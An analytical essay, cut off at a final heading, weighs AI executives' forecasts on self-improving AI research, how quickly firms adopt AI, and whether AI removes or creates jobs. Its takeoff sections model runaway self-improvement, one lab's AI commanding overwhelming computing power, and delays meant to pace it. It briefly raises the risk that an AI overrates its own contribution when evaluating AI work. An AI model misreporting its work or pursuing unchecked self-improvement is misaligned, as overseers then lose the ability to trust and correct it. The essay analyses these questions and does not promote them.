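Suppose a lab keeps its staff and chips fixed and takes 30 days to gain its next ECI point. Each point after that requires 15 per cent more research than the one before. Suppose also that doubling research productivity halves the time the research takes.

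If each point makes research 9 per cent more productive, the second point takes 30 × 1.15 ÷ 1.09 days, or nearly 32. If each point makes research 20 per cent more productive, the strength of the loop is 1 × 0.20 × 6.5, or 1.3, and the second point takes 30 × 1.15 ÷ 1.20 days, or just under 29. A difference of three days hardly seems worth arguing about, but it compounds:

| ECI point | Days it takes at 9 per cent | Days it takes at 20 per cent |
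|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 30 |
| 2nd | 32 | 29 |
| 11th | 51 | 20 |
| 21st | 88 | 13 |
| 51st | 437 | 4 |

In the 20 per cent case, the waiting times shrink fast enough that their total is finite. No matter how many points the lab gains, they all fit into 720 days. Economists call this an intelligence explosion, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. A real lab would run short of something else before reaching infinity, but it might first make decades' worth of ordinary progress. At 9 per cent, the same lab gains fewer than 16 points in 720 days.

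People who believe in a fast takeoff and people who expect steady progress may disagree about little. Both can think that AI helps with AI research and that ideas get harder to find, yet predict very different futures because one says 9 per cent and the other says 20.

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still make a large difference while a lab is growing. If its strength stays at 0.59, the loop eventually makes algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast as the same growth in other research effort would alone. (The multiplier is 1 / (1 − 0.585).) Progress can therefore speed up in calendar time even though each gain takes more research effort than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* makes this point about research in general. Amodei could be right that AI has made progress drastically faster even if Cunningham and colleagues are right that the acceleration would not last without more people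 and chips.

### How reliable the 0.59 is

Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as very rough, and its result depends heavily on the growth rate they assume for algorithmic efficiency, which is a factor of 3 a year. Published estimates range from about 2.5 at the frontier to 10, though they don't all cover the same parts of the training process. With the other numbers unchanged, using 2.5 lowers the strength of the loop to about 0.49, while using 10 raises it to about 1.23, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

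The growth of research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, but efficiency isn't, labs are getting less for each unit of effort and the loop's strength is below 0.59.

The 9 per cent figure depends on engineers' estimates of their own productivity. In a survey by METR, which tests AI systems and employs the study's lead author, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported a factor of about 4 with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Small differences in such estimates could change the conclusion, because research productivity takes about 16 points to quadruple at 9 per cent a point, but about ten at 15 per cent.

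Engineers may not be very good at judging this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined Anthropic's February risk report, cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

This second criticism matters because people often treat full automation as the moment when takeoff begins. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, full automation does not guarantee takeoff, because a fully automated lab could still face steeply rising difficulty. A lab that still employs many people could also pass the threshold if AI made them productive enough.

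So the calculation is decent evidence that self-improvement is near the point where it could sustain itself, but not strong evidence that it is still below that point. Cunningham and colleagues think self-improvement has been getting stronger.

### Measurements from inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published more than most companies about AI's role in building AI. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is AL4 on the company's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any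 area that Anthropic measured.

Claude's share of the work rose very fast, from 1 to 26 per cent in six months, but that share does not measure the speed of progress. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74 per cent as long, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because supervising Claude takes time.

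Anthropic derived the shares from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports Anthropic's acknowledgement that labs have no standard way to measure such shares and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. If the AI overrated its own contribution in both February and August, this would distort the shares themselves more than the change between them, but a newer model might rate differently from an older one.

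Anthropic wrote in June that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but it doesn't claim that its research has sped up as much. In a system card for one of its models, the company reported no sustained twofold acceleration in research progress. If this was still true in September, Amodei's "drastically faster" meant less than twice as fast.

Part of the explanation is that writing code was only one step of the work. Human review of the code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the remaining parts of a process limit the benefit of speeding up one part.

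Labs also need people to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill that researchers call taste. Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at this too. *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent in five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent. This evidence is limited because the comparison covers only one problem and two people.

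Anthropic thinks the trend is unlikely to stall because it has seen no flattening so far. It describes several possible futures and places itself in the one where efficiency keeps rising and people still choose the direction, so that a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The Decoder contrasts this with Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement. By the company's own account, the acceleration Amodei described in September is not yet a takeoff.

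### Why a takeoff might stall

*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an older argument for takeoff, estimates that better software has driven about half of recent AI progress, and that software progress might become ten times as fast once AI can fully automate AI research. If the other half, which comes from more computing power, continued at the same pace, total progress would be about 5.5 times as fast. The presentation lists possible obstacles, such as diminishing returns, the need to retrain new models from scratch and the cost of experiments, but concludes that none is decisive.

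The need to run experiments looks like the most serious of these obstacles. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was used for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A lab that suddenly gained a million excellent AI researchers would have no more chips than before to test their ideas on. Most of the new researchers would have to wait, or run smaller experiments and hope that the results carried over to large models. How much they could achieve by thinking harder about fewer experiments is probably the most important unknown here. Cunningham and colleagues report that attempts to measure whether researchers can substitute for computing power have been inconclusive.

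A takeoff could also run for a while and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, the other would still need half the original amount, so overall efficiency could only double. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary takeoff a growth spurt, and expect AI to help most where a lab can easily check the answer.

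Money could keep a weak self-improvement loop going, because better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which produce better AI. AI companies' revenue has about tripled each year, although most of their spending still comes from outside investors. Cunningham and colleagues leave this larger loop out of their main calculation because it works more slowly. Building a data centre takes much longer than changing a line of code, and investors may lose patience before the revenue arrives.

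People might also deliberately slow the loop. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving future ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that after self-improvement takes off, Claude needs six more generations to reach the level he worries about, so the waits would add only 84 days. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), which would add 12 to 18 months over six generations. An 18-month delay would matter little if the six generations took 20 years anyway, but it would make up most of the total time if they otherwise took six months.

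### Zuckerberg's hundredfold gain

Zuckerberg worries less about the speed of a takeoff than about only one lab having self-improving AI. In his August essay for Meta, he argued that once AI can improve itself, any lab that doesn't let it direct a substantial amount of computing power towards improving itself will fall behind. Such an AI could in theory get "100x or more" intelligence out of each gigawatt. If it had 1 per cent of the world's computing power, a hundredfold gain would make that share equivalent to 100 per cent of today's total, against 99 per cent for everyone else combined.

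Zuckerberg's answer is that several labs should give self-improvement enough computing power to stay competitive, while people direct the significant majority of it towards their own goals. But a majority of the chips isn't enough if a self-improving AI uses its share far more efficiently. With 10 per cent of the world's chips, used 100 times as efficiently, it would have 1,000 units of effective computing power, against 90 for the rest. People stay ahead only if the chips they direct get the same improvements soon afterwards. Zuckerberg thinks labs copy each other's innovations within months, so he may be assuming this.

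How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the strength of the loop. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, a hundredfold gain takes a little over four years, and being two months behind matters little. In the 20 per cent case above, a lab eventually gains a point every four days, so a rival two months behind would trail by at least 15 points. The competition that Zuckerberg relies on to keep superintelligence in check would therefore work much better in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

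### Do beliefs about takeoff explain the disagreement?

Predicted arrival dates explain rather little of the disagreement about disruption. If an earlier date led people to predict more disruption, Altman would be the most worried and Hassabis one of the calmest. Altman thinks the singularity has started but doesn't expect a jobs apocalypse. Hassabis thinks AGI is still to come, yet his forecast is among the most dramatic of the six.

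Amodei and Zuckerberg both expect AI far beyond today's within a few years, and both think self-improvement could give whoever controls it enormous power. Yet Amodei sees a decent chance of large and lasting job losses, while Zuckerberg predicts more employment over time. Zuckerberg bases his prediction on how AI will be used, not on when it will arrive. He thinks the outcome depends on whether AI mostly extends what individuals can do or mostly automates their work, and he expects a much harder transition if labs that focus on automation take the lead.

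Beliefs about self-improvement better explain how urgently the executives want to act. Amodei says the self-improvement loop is already speeding up progress, and he wants to slow it down. Zuckerberg sees the same loop as a reason to keep going, since he fears a world in which only one lab has a self-improving AI. Their shared belief in a fast takeoff therefore doesn't predict which of them wants to slow down.

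The missing arrival date in Huang's forecast may not matter much either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve AI from the broad abilities that raise economic output. Making a training program run faster is a well-defined optimisation problem, and computers already beat people at many of those. An AI that doubles its own efficiency every month might still be bad at less well-defined tasks, such as calming an angry customer. Similarly, an AI with some of the weaknesses Hassabis lists, such as a poor memory and no continual learning, could still find faster ways to train its successor. In that case AI research could take off several years before AGI in Hassabis's sense, and most of Huang's workers would notice only that their work software was improving faster.

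## How long businesses take to use what AI can do

Firms may take years to start relying on something AI can already do. Forecasters who give a single date for AI often leave out this delay.

Suleyman's best-known forecast has this problem. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that he expected AI to reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks. He said that most of the work lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people do at a computer "will be fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", as The Decoder quoted him. Mynavi News' *Microsoft AI部門のCEO、AIによる雇用への影響は全体の約5%と投稿* (2026) puts the deadline between February and August 2027.

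### What Suleyman predicted

Suleyman could mean that AI will be able to do these tasks by 2027, or that firms will have handed them over by then. In spring 2027, an AI might be able to prepare a tax return as well as any accountant, while insurers refuse to cover returns that no accountant has prepared. His forecast would then be correct in the first sense but not the second.

*Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026), a Financial Times column that ran in The Irish Times, found it unclear whether Suleyman meant that AI would be able to do the work or that it would actually be doing it. "Human-level performance" describes an ability, but "fully automated" usually describes work that people no longer do. He also expected that creating a new model would become "like creating a podcast or writing a blog" and that every organisation could have an AI designed for its needs (Angelo,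 *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, 2026). Someone who believes that has little reason to expect a long delay before businesses use what AI can do, so he may well have meant both.

In June, Suleyman clarified on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* that he had meant tasks, not jobs, but he still didn't make clear how soon he expects firms to change.

Mynavi News suggests that Suleyman's February forecast need not conflict with the Acemoglu estimate he shared in October, because Suleyman was describing what AI could do and Acemoglu's 5 per cent is what firms will actually automate. This only partly reconciles them, because Acemoglu also estimates what AI will be able to do. That estimate, 20 per cent, leaves out tasks that need judgement, which lawyers and project managers use all the time. If AI can do most of their computer work by August 2027, 20 per cent is probably too low, however slowly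 firms adopt AI.

### Why 99 per cent may not be enough

In his October post introducing Acemoglu's essay, Suleyman wrote that "even 99% accuracy isn't enough for full automation" and that the last 1 per cent is the hard part, according to Asianet Newsable. He may have been summarising Acemoglu, who has made the same complaint about his dictation software.

The argument is strongest for long tasks, because small error rates compound. If an AI has the same chance of getting each step right, its chance of completing the whole task without a mistake is:

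**chance of success = (reliability per step)^(number of steps)**

If each step of a 100-step task is 99 per cent reliable, the whole task succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. If each step is 99.9 per cent reliable, that rises to about 90 per cent.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent | 0.004 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |
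| 99.99 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent |

Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent sounds like a small improvement, but it means getting rid of nine out of every ten mistakes.

The formula applies only if mistakes are independent of each other and nobody corrects them, and neither is true of most office work. Suppose an AI handles invoices in 100 steps each, and all its mistakes come from the 1 per cent of invoices that are handwritten, where it gets every step wrong. Its average reliability per step is 99 per cent, but it completes 99 per cent of the invoices correctly, not the 37 per cent the formula gives. The firm can give the handwritten ones to a person.

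Checking helps too. If a reviewer catches and fixes half of the mistakes in a 100-step task, the success rate rises from 37 to 61 per cent, and if the reviewer fixes nine out of ten, to about 90 per cent. The reviewer could be another AI, though a copy of the same model may miss mistakes it would have made.

The AI can also try again if its finished work is easy to check. Five independent attempts at a task with a 37 per cent success rate give about a 90 per cent chance that at least one is correct. Programmers can often find a correct attempt by running tests on the code, but lawyers can't test five versions of a legal strategy before a trial. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he is very confident about tasks with checkable results, such as coding, and a little less sure about planning a mission to Mars or writing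 a novel.

People make mistakes too, and employers hire accountants knowing this. So 99 per cent accuracy rules out full automation only where people do better, or where an AI's mistakes do more damage or are harder to spot. The remaining errors are a good reason to expect firms to keep a person checking the work, but a much weaker reason to expect them not to use AI.

### Amodei's two curves

Amodei thinks AI could match or exceed people within about two years, but he expects it to take up to five to eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. The difference is mostly the time businesses take to adopt AI. In the February 2026 interview, he said AI's abilities and its spread through the economy are both growing exponentially and fast, with the spread lagging behind. He expects AI to spread much faster than any previous technology, "but not infinitely fast".

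He told Patel he was 90 per cent sure that there would be a country of geniuses in a datacenter within ten years, and had a roughly 50/50 hunch that it would take one to two years, or perhaps three. He was less certain how long trillions of dollars in revenue would then take to arrive. He thought it could be one or two years, or even five, although he was sceptical that it would take that long.

Two years for the technology and two for its spread make four, which fits inside his five-year forecast for jobs. With three years for the technology and five for its spread, the total is eight, and the jobs forecast probably fails even though AI has arrived roughly when he expected. (Revenue and job losses needn't move together, so this is only a rough check.)

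His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Startups adopt it many months earlier than, say, a large company that sells food, although developers at both could in principle start using it right away. The large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool. Its leaders have to decide that it is worth perhaps $50 million, explain this to the managers two levels below them, and work out how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Someone may also have to change security permissions or rewrite an old program before the tool works properly.

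Amodei's evidence for fast diffusion is Anthropic's revenue, which grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. This growth shows that customers badly want the product, but revenue doesn't measure how much work they have handed over to it. A company that buys 3,000 subscriptions adds to revenue even if half of its developers rarely log in.

Amodei's spending plans show how unsure he is about the pace of adoption. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to guess its future demand. If its revenue kept growing tenfold each year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if Amodei bought $1 trillion a year of computing power and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. So he buys less than his own growth curve implies, because he is willing to bet the company on AI's progress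 but not on customers adopting it on schedule. This caution could also slow adoption by leaving too little computing power for customers to use.

Amodei has predicted change too soon before. In 2025 he said that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this came true at Anthropic and at some other places. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, argues that he had become too optimistic about coding, or at least about how quickly AI coding would spread. Claude can spread more easily at Anthropic than almost anywhere else, so Anthropic's experience is a poor guide to how quickly the average insurer will adopt it.

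### Is slow adoption just weak AI?

Patel told Amodei that diffusion is "cope", an excuse people use when the AI can't do the job. Firms go to the trouble of hiring people all the time, and pay them more than $50 trillion a year in wages. He argues that an AI should be easier to hire than a person, because it can read a company's entire message history in minutes and share what it learns with its other copies, and a firm that has vetted one copy can hire as many more as it likes. If firms still prefer people, Patel thinks the AI must lack abilities that people have.

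Patel has spent years building AI tools for jobs such as picking the best clips from a transcript, which looks like an ideal task for a language model. The AI does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he still hires people because he can teach them to get better over months. Amodei replied that a model can learn much of what Patel would teach a person by reading the relevant material, as it does with a company's code. Patel pointed out that programmers are unusual in having so much of what they know written down.

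The Financial Times column supports Patel on this point. Much of what a firm knows exists only in the heads of people across its departments, who pass it on in meetings, so an AI that reads every message will still miss it. The column cites a study of Norwegian workers, who spent an average of 12 per cent of their hours in meetings, mostly planning, solving problems, sharing information and coordinating projects. But meetings offer little protection from AI if the other 88 per cent of working hours go on everything else, including whatever people do at a computer.

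Patel is probably right about many tasks, but AI's limitations can't be the whole explanation. The startup and the food company can buy the same Claude Code, so the months-long gap between them must come from differences between the companies.

Slow adoption is reassuring only if it continues once AI improves, so it matters who is right about the cause. If most firms are holding back because AI can't learn on the job, a model that does learn might spread very quickly, and workers would get little warning from today's low usage. If the main obstacle is approvals and reorganisation, firms will still need time for these when the better model arrives.

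### Electric motors and the case for decades

The best-known historical argument for a long delay is the economic historian Paul David's 1990 account of factory electrification. A steam-powered factory had a central engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which gained them fairly little. The big gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. American factories largely made this change in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

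Noahpinion's *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* suggests that AI companies may be repeating the factory owners' mistake of replacing the engine but keeping the shafts. If they treat AI as a replacement for a person, they may overlook more productive and profitable uses. For example, an insurer might replace each adjuster with an AI but keep the same forms, departments and approvals.

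In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. Narayanan restated this position in a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* His team at Princeton studies what besides capability determines whether AI agents are useful in practice. He accepts that recursive self-improvement could cause a break that their framework doesn't cover, but he thinks no milestone a company reaches in its lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

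AI could spread faster than electricity did because it needs far less new equipment. Factory owners had to buy motors and often put up new buildings, whereas most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection. AI can also do part of its own installation. Amodei listed old software among the causes of delay, but added that the model can rewrite it if someone tells it to.

But only some of the delay is technical. In an afternoon, AI can write the code that connects it to an insurer's records, and it can also draft the security review. People still have to decide who pays when it wrongly rejects a claim, and an insurer may not want to rush that decision. Medicine is slower still. Amodei noted that getting a COVID vaccine to everyone took a year and a half, and that polio persists decades after the invention of a vaccine.

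Competition might push businesses to adopt AI sooner. A new firm can organise itself around AI from the start, and if it charges half as much as its older rivals, they will have to change quickly or lose their customers. Competition should speed up adoption more in marketing, where anyone can set up an agency, than in hospitals or banking, where a newcomer may need years to get a licence.

Forty years therefore looks too long for most office work, and Amodei's one or two years looks too short for any industry in which regulators have to approve the change. The forecasts differ greatly:

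| Forecaster | Delay between AI being able to do the work and firms using it widely |
|---|---|
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Almost none, if he meant that firms would hand the tasks over |
| Amodei | One or two years until trillions in revenue, or five at a stretch |
| Acemoglu | Firms automate about a quarter of the possible tasks in ten years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades |

### Hassabis, Altman, Huang and Zuckerberg

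Hassabis allows a decade for shakeout and adaptation, considerably longer than Amodei does. Altman's prediction for the end of 2027 is about what people will expect of AI, and those expectations can change long before their employers do. Huang's forecast for jobs is compatible with almost any speed of adoption, because even a small change to a job, such as using AI to write emails, would fit it.

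Zuckerberg's personal agents could reach people without going through lawyers like the food company's. Billions of people already use Meta's apps, and if the agent is free, as the apps are, a person could start using it the same day without asking a manager. AI might then become part of daily life very quickly. It would speed up adoption less in offices, because an employee's personal agent still needs permission to open the company's files, and the employer has good reasons to refuse.

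### What the adoption figures count

Adoption figures depend heavily on whether they measure firms, workers or tasks. If ten of a company's 100 employees use AI for a tenth of their tasks, a survey of firms counts the company as an AI user, a survey of workers finds that 10 per cent use AI, and a survey of tasks finds that AI is involved in 1 per cent.

Mynavi News reports a Google survey that put AI use at 21 per cent in general occupations and full automation at less than 10 per cent of tasks. If Suleyman's forecast was about what firms will do, the second figure is the relevant one, because he was forecasting full automation. It is well below the "most" he predicted, although the survey covers a wider range of work than he was talking about. According to a 2025 Thomson Reuters report that Angelo cites, lawyers, accountants and auditors were still trying AI out on specific tasks such as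 document review when he made the forecast, with marginal gains in productivity.

Heavy use doesn't guarantee large benefits either. AI was already writing 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic when Amodei told Patel that coding models were making work perhaps 15–20 per cent faster overall, up from about 5 per cent six months earlier. Acemoglu wrote in Mint that many businesses feel pressure to adopt AI before they know how it can help them. If he is right, some of the growth in adoption reflects managers' fear of being left behind, and usage could rise for years without much change in what firms produce.

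Some workers expect a delay between AI becoming able to do their work and their employers acting on it. In a survey that Anthropic published in June 2026, more than a third of the Claude users who responded thought AI would be able to do most or nearly all of their work within 12 months. Only 10 per cent thought they were likely to lose their jobs in that time.

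## Whether AI removes jobs or creates them

Many of those Claude users could be right about both. When AI takes over most of someone's tasks, the employer may need fewer people, or may want everyone to do more of the work AI still can't do. In his best-known forecast, Amodei predicts that employers will need far fewer people, at least in junior roles, while Huang thinks they will hire more.

### Amodei's forecast and his reason for it

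In May 2025, Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. He could imagine cancer being cured and the economy growing 10 per cent a year while "20% of people don't have jobs". At the time, companies used AI mainly to help their staff, but he expected them to switch to having it do the work, perhaps within a couple of years. Axios suggested that employers might first stop opening new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace existing staff with agents, which would affect people looking for a first job before those already employed.

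Amodei's reason is that AI substitutes for thinking in general, whereas earlier machines took over particular kinds of work. A typist who lost her job to the word processor could learn to handle customer complaints, but AI can learn that too. At Davos in January 2026, he talked about AI's "cognitive breadth", according to the Miami Herald. AI could hit finance, consulting, law and tech at the same time, so a junior analyst couldn't escape by becoming a paralegal.

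New kinds of work might not help either. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a commentary on Amodei's January essay, explains that the jobs that would normally emerge are mostly cognitive, and AI is well placed to do those too. AI also rises through the levels of ability within each field, as it did in coding, where models went from mediocre to very strong. Amodei therefore fears that AI could displace people according to their ability rather than their profession. An AI that outperforms someone at accounting would probably outperform them at marketing too.

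Amodei disagrees with people who expect the human touch to save most jobs. He accepts that some tasks need a person, but doubts that there are enough of them to employ nearly everyone. He gives the example of his sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy and found that Claude had a better bedside manner than the people treating her, according to CXM World's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Discusses Customer Service Among AI Risks*. One patient's experience is weak evidence, but his doubt about the number of such tasks is reasonable.

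### Huang's reply

Huang accepts part of Amodei's logic. In July 2025 he told Axios that the warning would be "absolutely correct" if people had no new ideas and today's work were all that humanity would ever need (Axios, *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario*). He told CNN that productivity gains turn into job losses only "if the world runs out of ideas" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs*, 2025). He is rejecting what economists call the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. Huang points out that both productivity and employment have risen over the last 300 years. He still expects some people to lose their jobs.

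Huang also argues that a job's purpose survives when AI takes over its tasks. His favourite example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. But the number of practising American radiologists grew by about 12 per cent between 2010 and 2022, according to a study that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Huang's explanation is that hospitals have a long backlog of patients, so reading scans faster lets them admit more people, which requires more radiologists and nurses.

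Radiology shows that a confident forecast that a profession will disappear can fail, but it is weaker evidence that AI creates jobs. Half of those twelve years came before Hinton spoke, and radiologists also consult other doctors, monitor patients and perform procedures, so AI could take over only part of the job. Another study projects that the profession will grow by 26 to 40 per cent by 2055, depending on whether the number of training places keeps expanding. That projection covers the supply of radiologists, not hospitals' demand for them once AI reads most scans.

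Huang expects the same of software. He says that if AI writes the code, companies will hire more engineers, because their "backlog of ideas" is so large. But that backlog creates jobs only if customers will pay for the results and if carrying out the ideas still takes people. Amodei's argument is that people might not be needed for that work.

At Stanford in April 2026, Huang said that most people who lose their jobs will lose them to somebody who uses AI (Angelo, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won’t lose your job to AI*). This is compatible with enormous job losses. If one accountant with AI can do the work of ten, and the firm has no more work to do, nine accountants lose their jobs to somebody who uses AI.

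### One formula for most of the dispute

Suppose that AI does 90 per cent of the tasks in a job at negligible cost, and people do the remaining 10 per cent. Each worker can then produce ten times as much. If wages are the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on the saving, the price falls to a tenth of what it was. How much more customers buy at that price depends on the demand elasticity, *e*. They will buy 10^*e* times as much, and it takes a tenth as many workers to produce each unit, so:

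**employment afterwards ÷ employment before = 10^*e* ÷ 10 = 10^(*e* − 1)**

In a town with 100 lawyers, an elasticity of 0.5 would mean people buy about 3.2 times as much legal work. 32 lawyers could do that work, so employment would fall by 68 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.2, people would buy nearly 16 times as much and the town would need 158 lawyers, a rise of 58 per cent. At an elasticity of exactly 1, it would still need 100.

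Huang is in effect claiming that elasticity is above 1 in most jobs, as all the backlogs would imply. In 2025, Amodei may have been assuming that it is well below 1, or that AI will soon do all of the work, including the last 10 per cent.

In May 2026 Amodei made a milder argument at a press briefing in New York, as Lichtenberg reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026). He said that if AI does 90 per cent of the job, "everyone does the 10%", which expands to fill their working time and makes them about ten times as productive. For everyone to keep their job while producing ten times as much, customers must buy ten times as much, so he was implicitly assuming a demand elasticity of 1.

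He also mentioned the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that Britain burned more coal in total as steam engines came to need less of it for the same work. Here labour takes the place of coal, so a true Jevons effect would need an elasticity above 1. He mentioned Amdahl's law too, which explains why output rises only tenfold when people still do a tenth of the work: they become the bottleneck. The law doesn't determine how many people employers would want.

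*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, published on the economist Alex Imas's Substack, also says that the outcome depends on elasticity and on how many different tasks a job involves. It recommends worrying a lot more about trucking and warehousing, presumably because those jobs involve few tasks. Huang is optimistic about truckers, and told Axios that many long-haul drivers would rather do short trips, sleep at home and let the truck drive itself between cities. But if a ten-hour journey needs a driver for only an hour at each end, freight has to grow fivefold to keep every driver employed.

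The formula describes one occupation at a time, so it leaves out jobs created in other occupations. Zuckerberg notes that 90 per cent of people were farmers before the Industrial Revolution. Machines made food much cheaper, but people can only eat so much, so farm employment collapsed. People spent the money they saved on other goods and services, and the farmers' children found work providing them.

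An elasticity of about 1 is therefore a natural starting point for the economy as a whole. If everything costs a tenth as much, people with the same money can buy ten times as much. This is the best argument for Amodei's milder view and for Huang's argument from history. It holds only if the money reaches people who spend it and what they buy takes some human work to produce.

### Costs, delays and junior staff

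The formula's optimistic result is sensitive to the cost of AI. In the town with an elasticity of 1.2, if AI costs 5 per cent of the old price instead of being free, the price falls to 15 per cent of its old level rather than 10. People then buy about 9.7 times as much, and the town needs 97 lawyers, which is 3 per cent fewer than before AI instead of 58 per cent more.

Costs other than wages matter even more. If wages are only half the cost of a scan, and the machine and the building make up the rest, then making the staff ten times as productive lowers the price by only 45 per cent. Employment would then fall by about 80 per cent at an elasticity of 1.2, and keeping everyone in work would take an elasticity of nearly 4. The extra scans would also create some work for people who build scanners, but Huang's argument still requires demand to respond much more strongly to price than "more than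 1" suggests.

Demand also takes time to grow. When legal advice becomes cheap, a small business may take years to start routinely asking a lawyer to check its contracts. If elasticity is 0.5 in the first few years and 1.2 in the end, the town goes from 100 lawyers to 32 before reaching 158. Amodei's 2025 forecast would look right for a while and Huang's would look right later, but the later hiring wouldn't undo the financial losses of lawyers who had been out of work.

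Amodei raised the same problem at the May briefing, saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that straining a system more than usual can cause "this big disruption". Even a slow technology can eventually hurt workers after a long period of apparent calm. Lichtenberg gives bank tellers as a cautionary example. Cash machines didn't eliminate their jobs at first, but the number of tellers fell sharply over two decades as customers stopped using branches.

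The formula also assumes that all workers are equally able to do the last 10 per cent. When AI takes over the document review that first-year associates do at a law firm, partners can spend the whole day on the judgement calls that remain. New graduates can't yet make those calls, because they would have learned how by reviewing documents. This is the best reason to expect entry-level jobs to go first, and it holds even if AI is nowhere near as good as a partner.

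Pay depends on which tasks are left. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, which draws on work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, explains that wages and employment can move in opposite directions. If AI removes the easy tasks, fewer people qualify for what remains, so wages can rise while employment falls. If it removes the hard tasks, more people qualify, so employment can rise while wages fall. Huang could therefore be right about the number of jobs in a profession even if its members earn much less.

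### When AI does all of it

If AI does a share *a* of the tasks, the formula becomes (1 − *a*)^(1 − *e*), as long as *a* is below 1. For a profession that starts with 100 people, it gives:

| Share of tasks AI does | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 32 | 100 | 158 |
| 99 per cent | 10 | 100 | 251 |
| 99.9 per cent | 3 | 100 | 398 |
| 100 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, employment keeps growing until production no longer needs any workers, then drops to zero however much customers buy. Elasticity determines the outcome only up to that point.

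Real demand would level off long before the third row, since nobody needs 4,000 times as much legal advice. But a profession can still grow for years because AI does most of its work, so healthy employment figures don't show what will happen when AI does the rest.

In *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no job on the US Labor Department's list of occupations in which Claude handles every task. For now, people still have some work to do in every profession, but McCrory says this could change if AI starts to automate innovation itself.

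Huang could answer that people will add new tasks to the job, because its purpose remains. But if AI can do every task that serves that purpose, including the new ones, the purpose doesn't protect anyone's job. A hospital will still want its patients diagnosed, but it cares more about the diagnosis than about who makes it. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI broadly replicates human cognition. In a footnote he argued that the speed of the change may overwhelm both the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage, another mechanism that people expect to protect workers. Zuckerberg relies on something very close to comparative advantage.

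### Zuckerberg's race and his scarce chips

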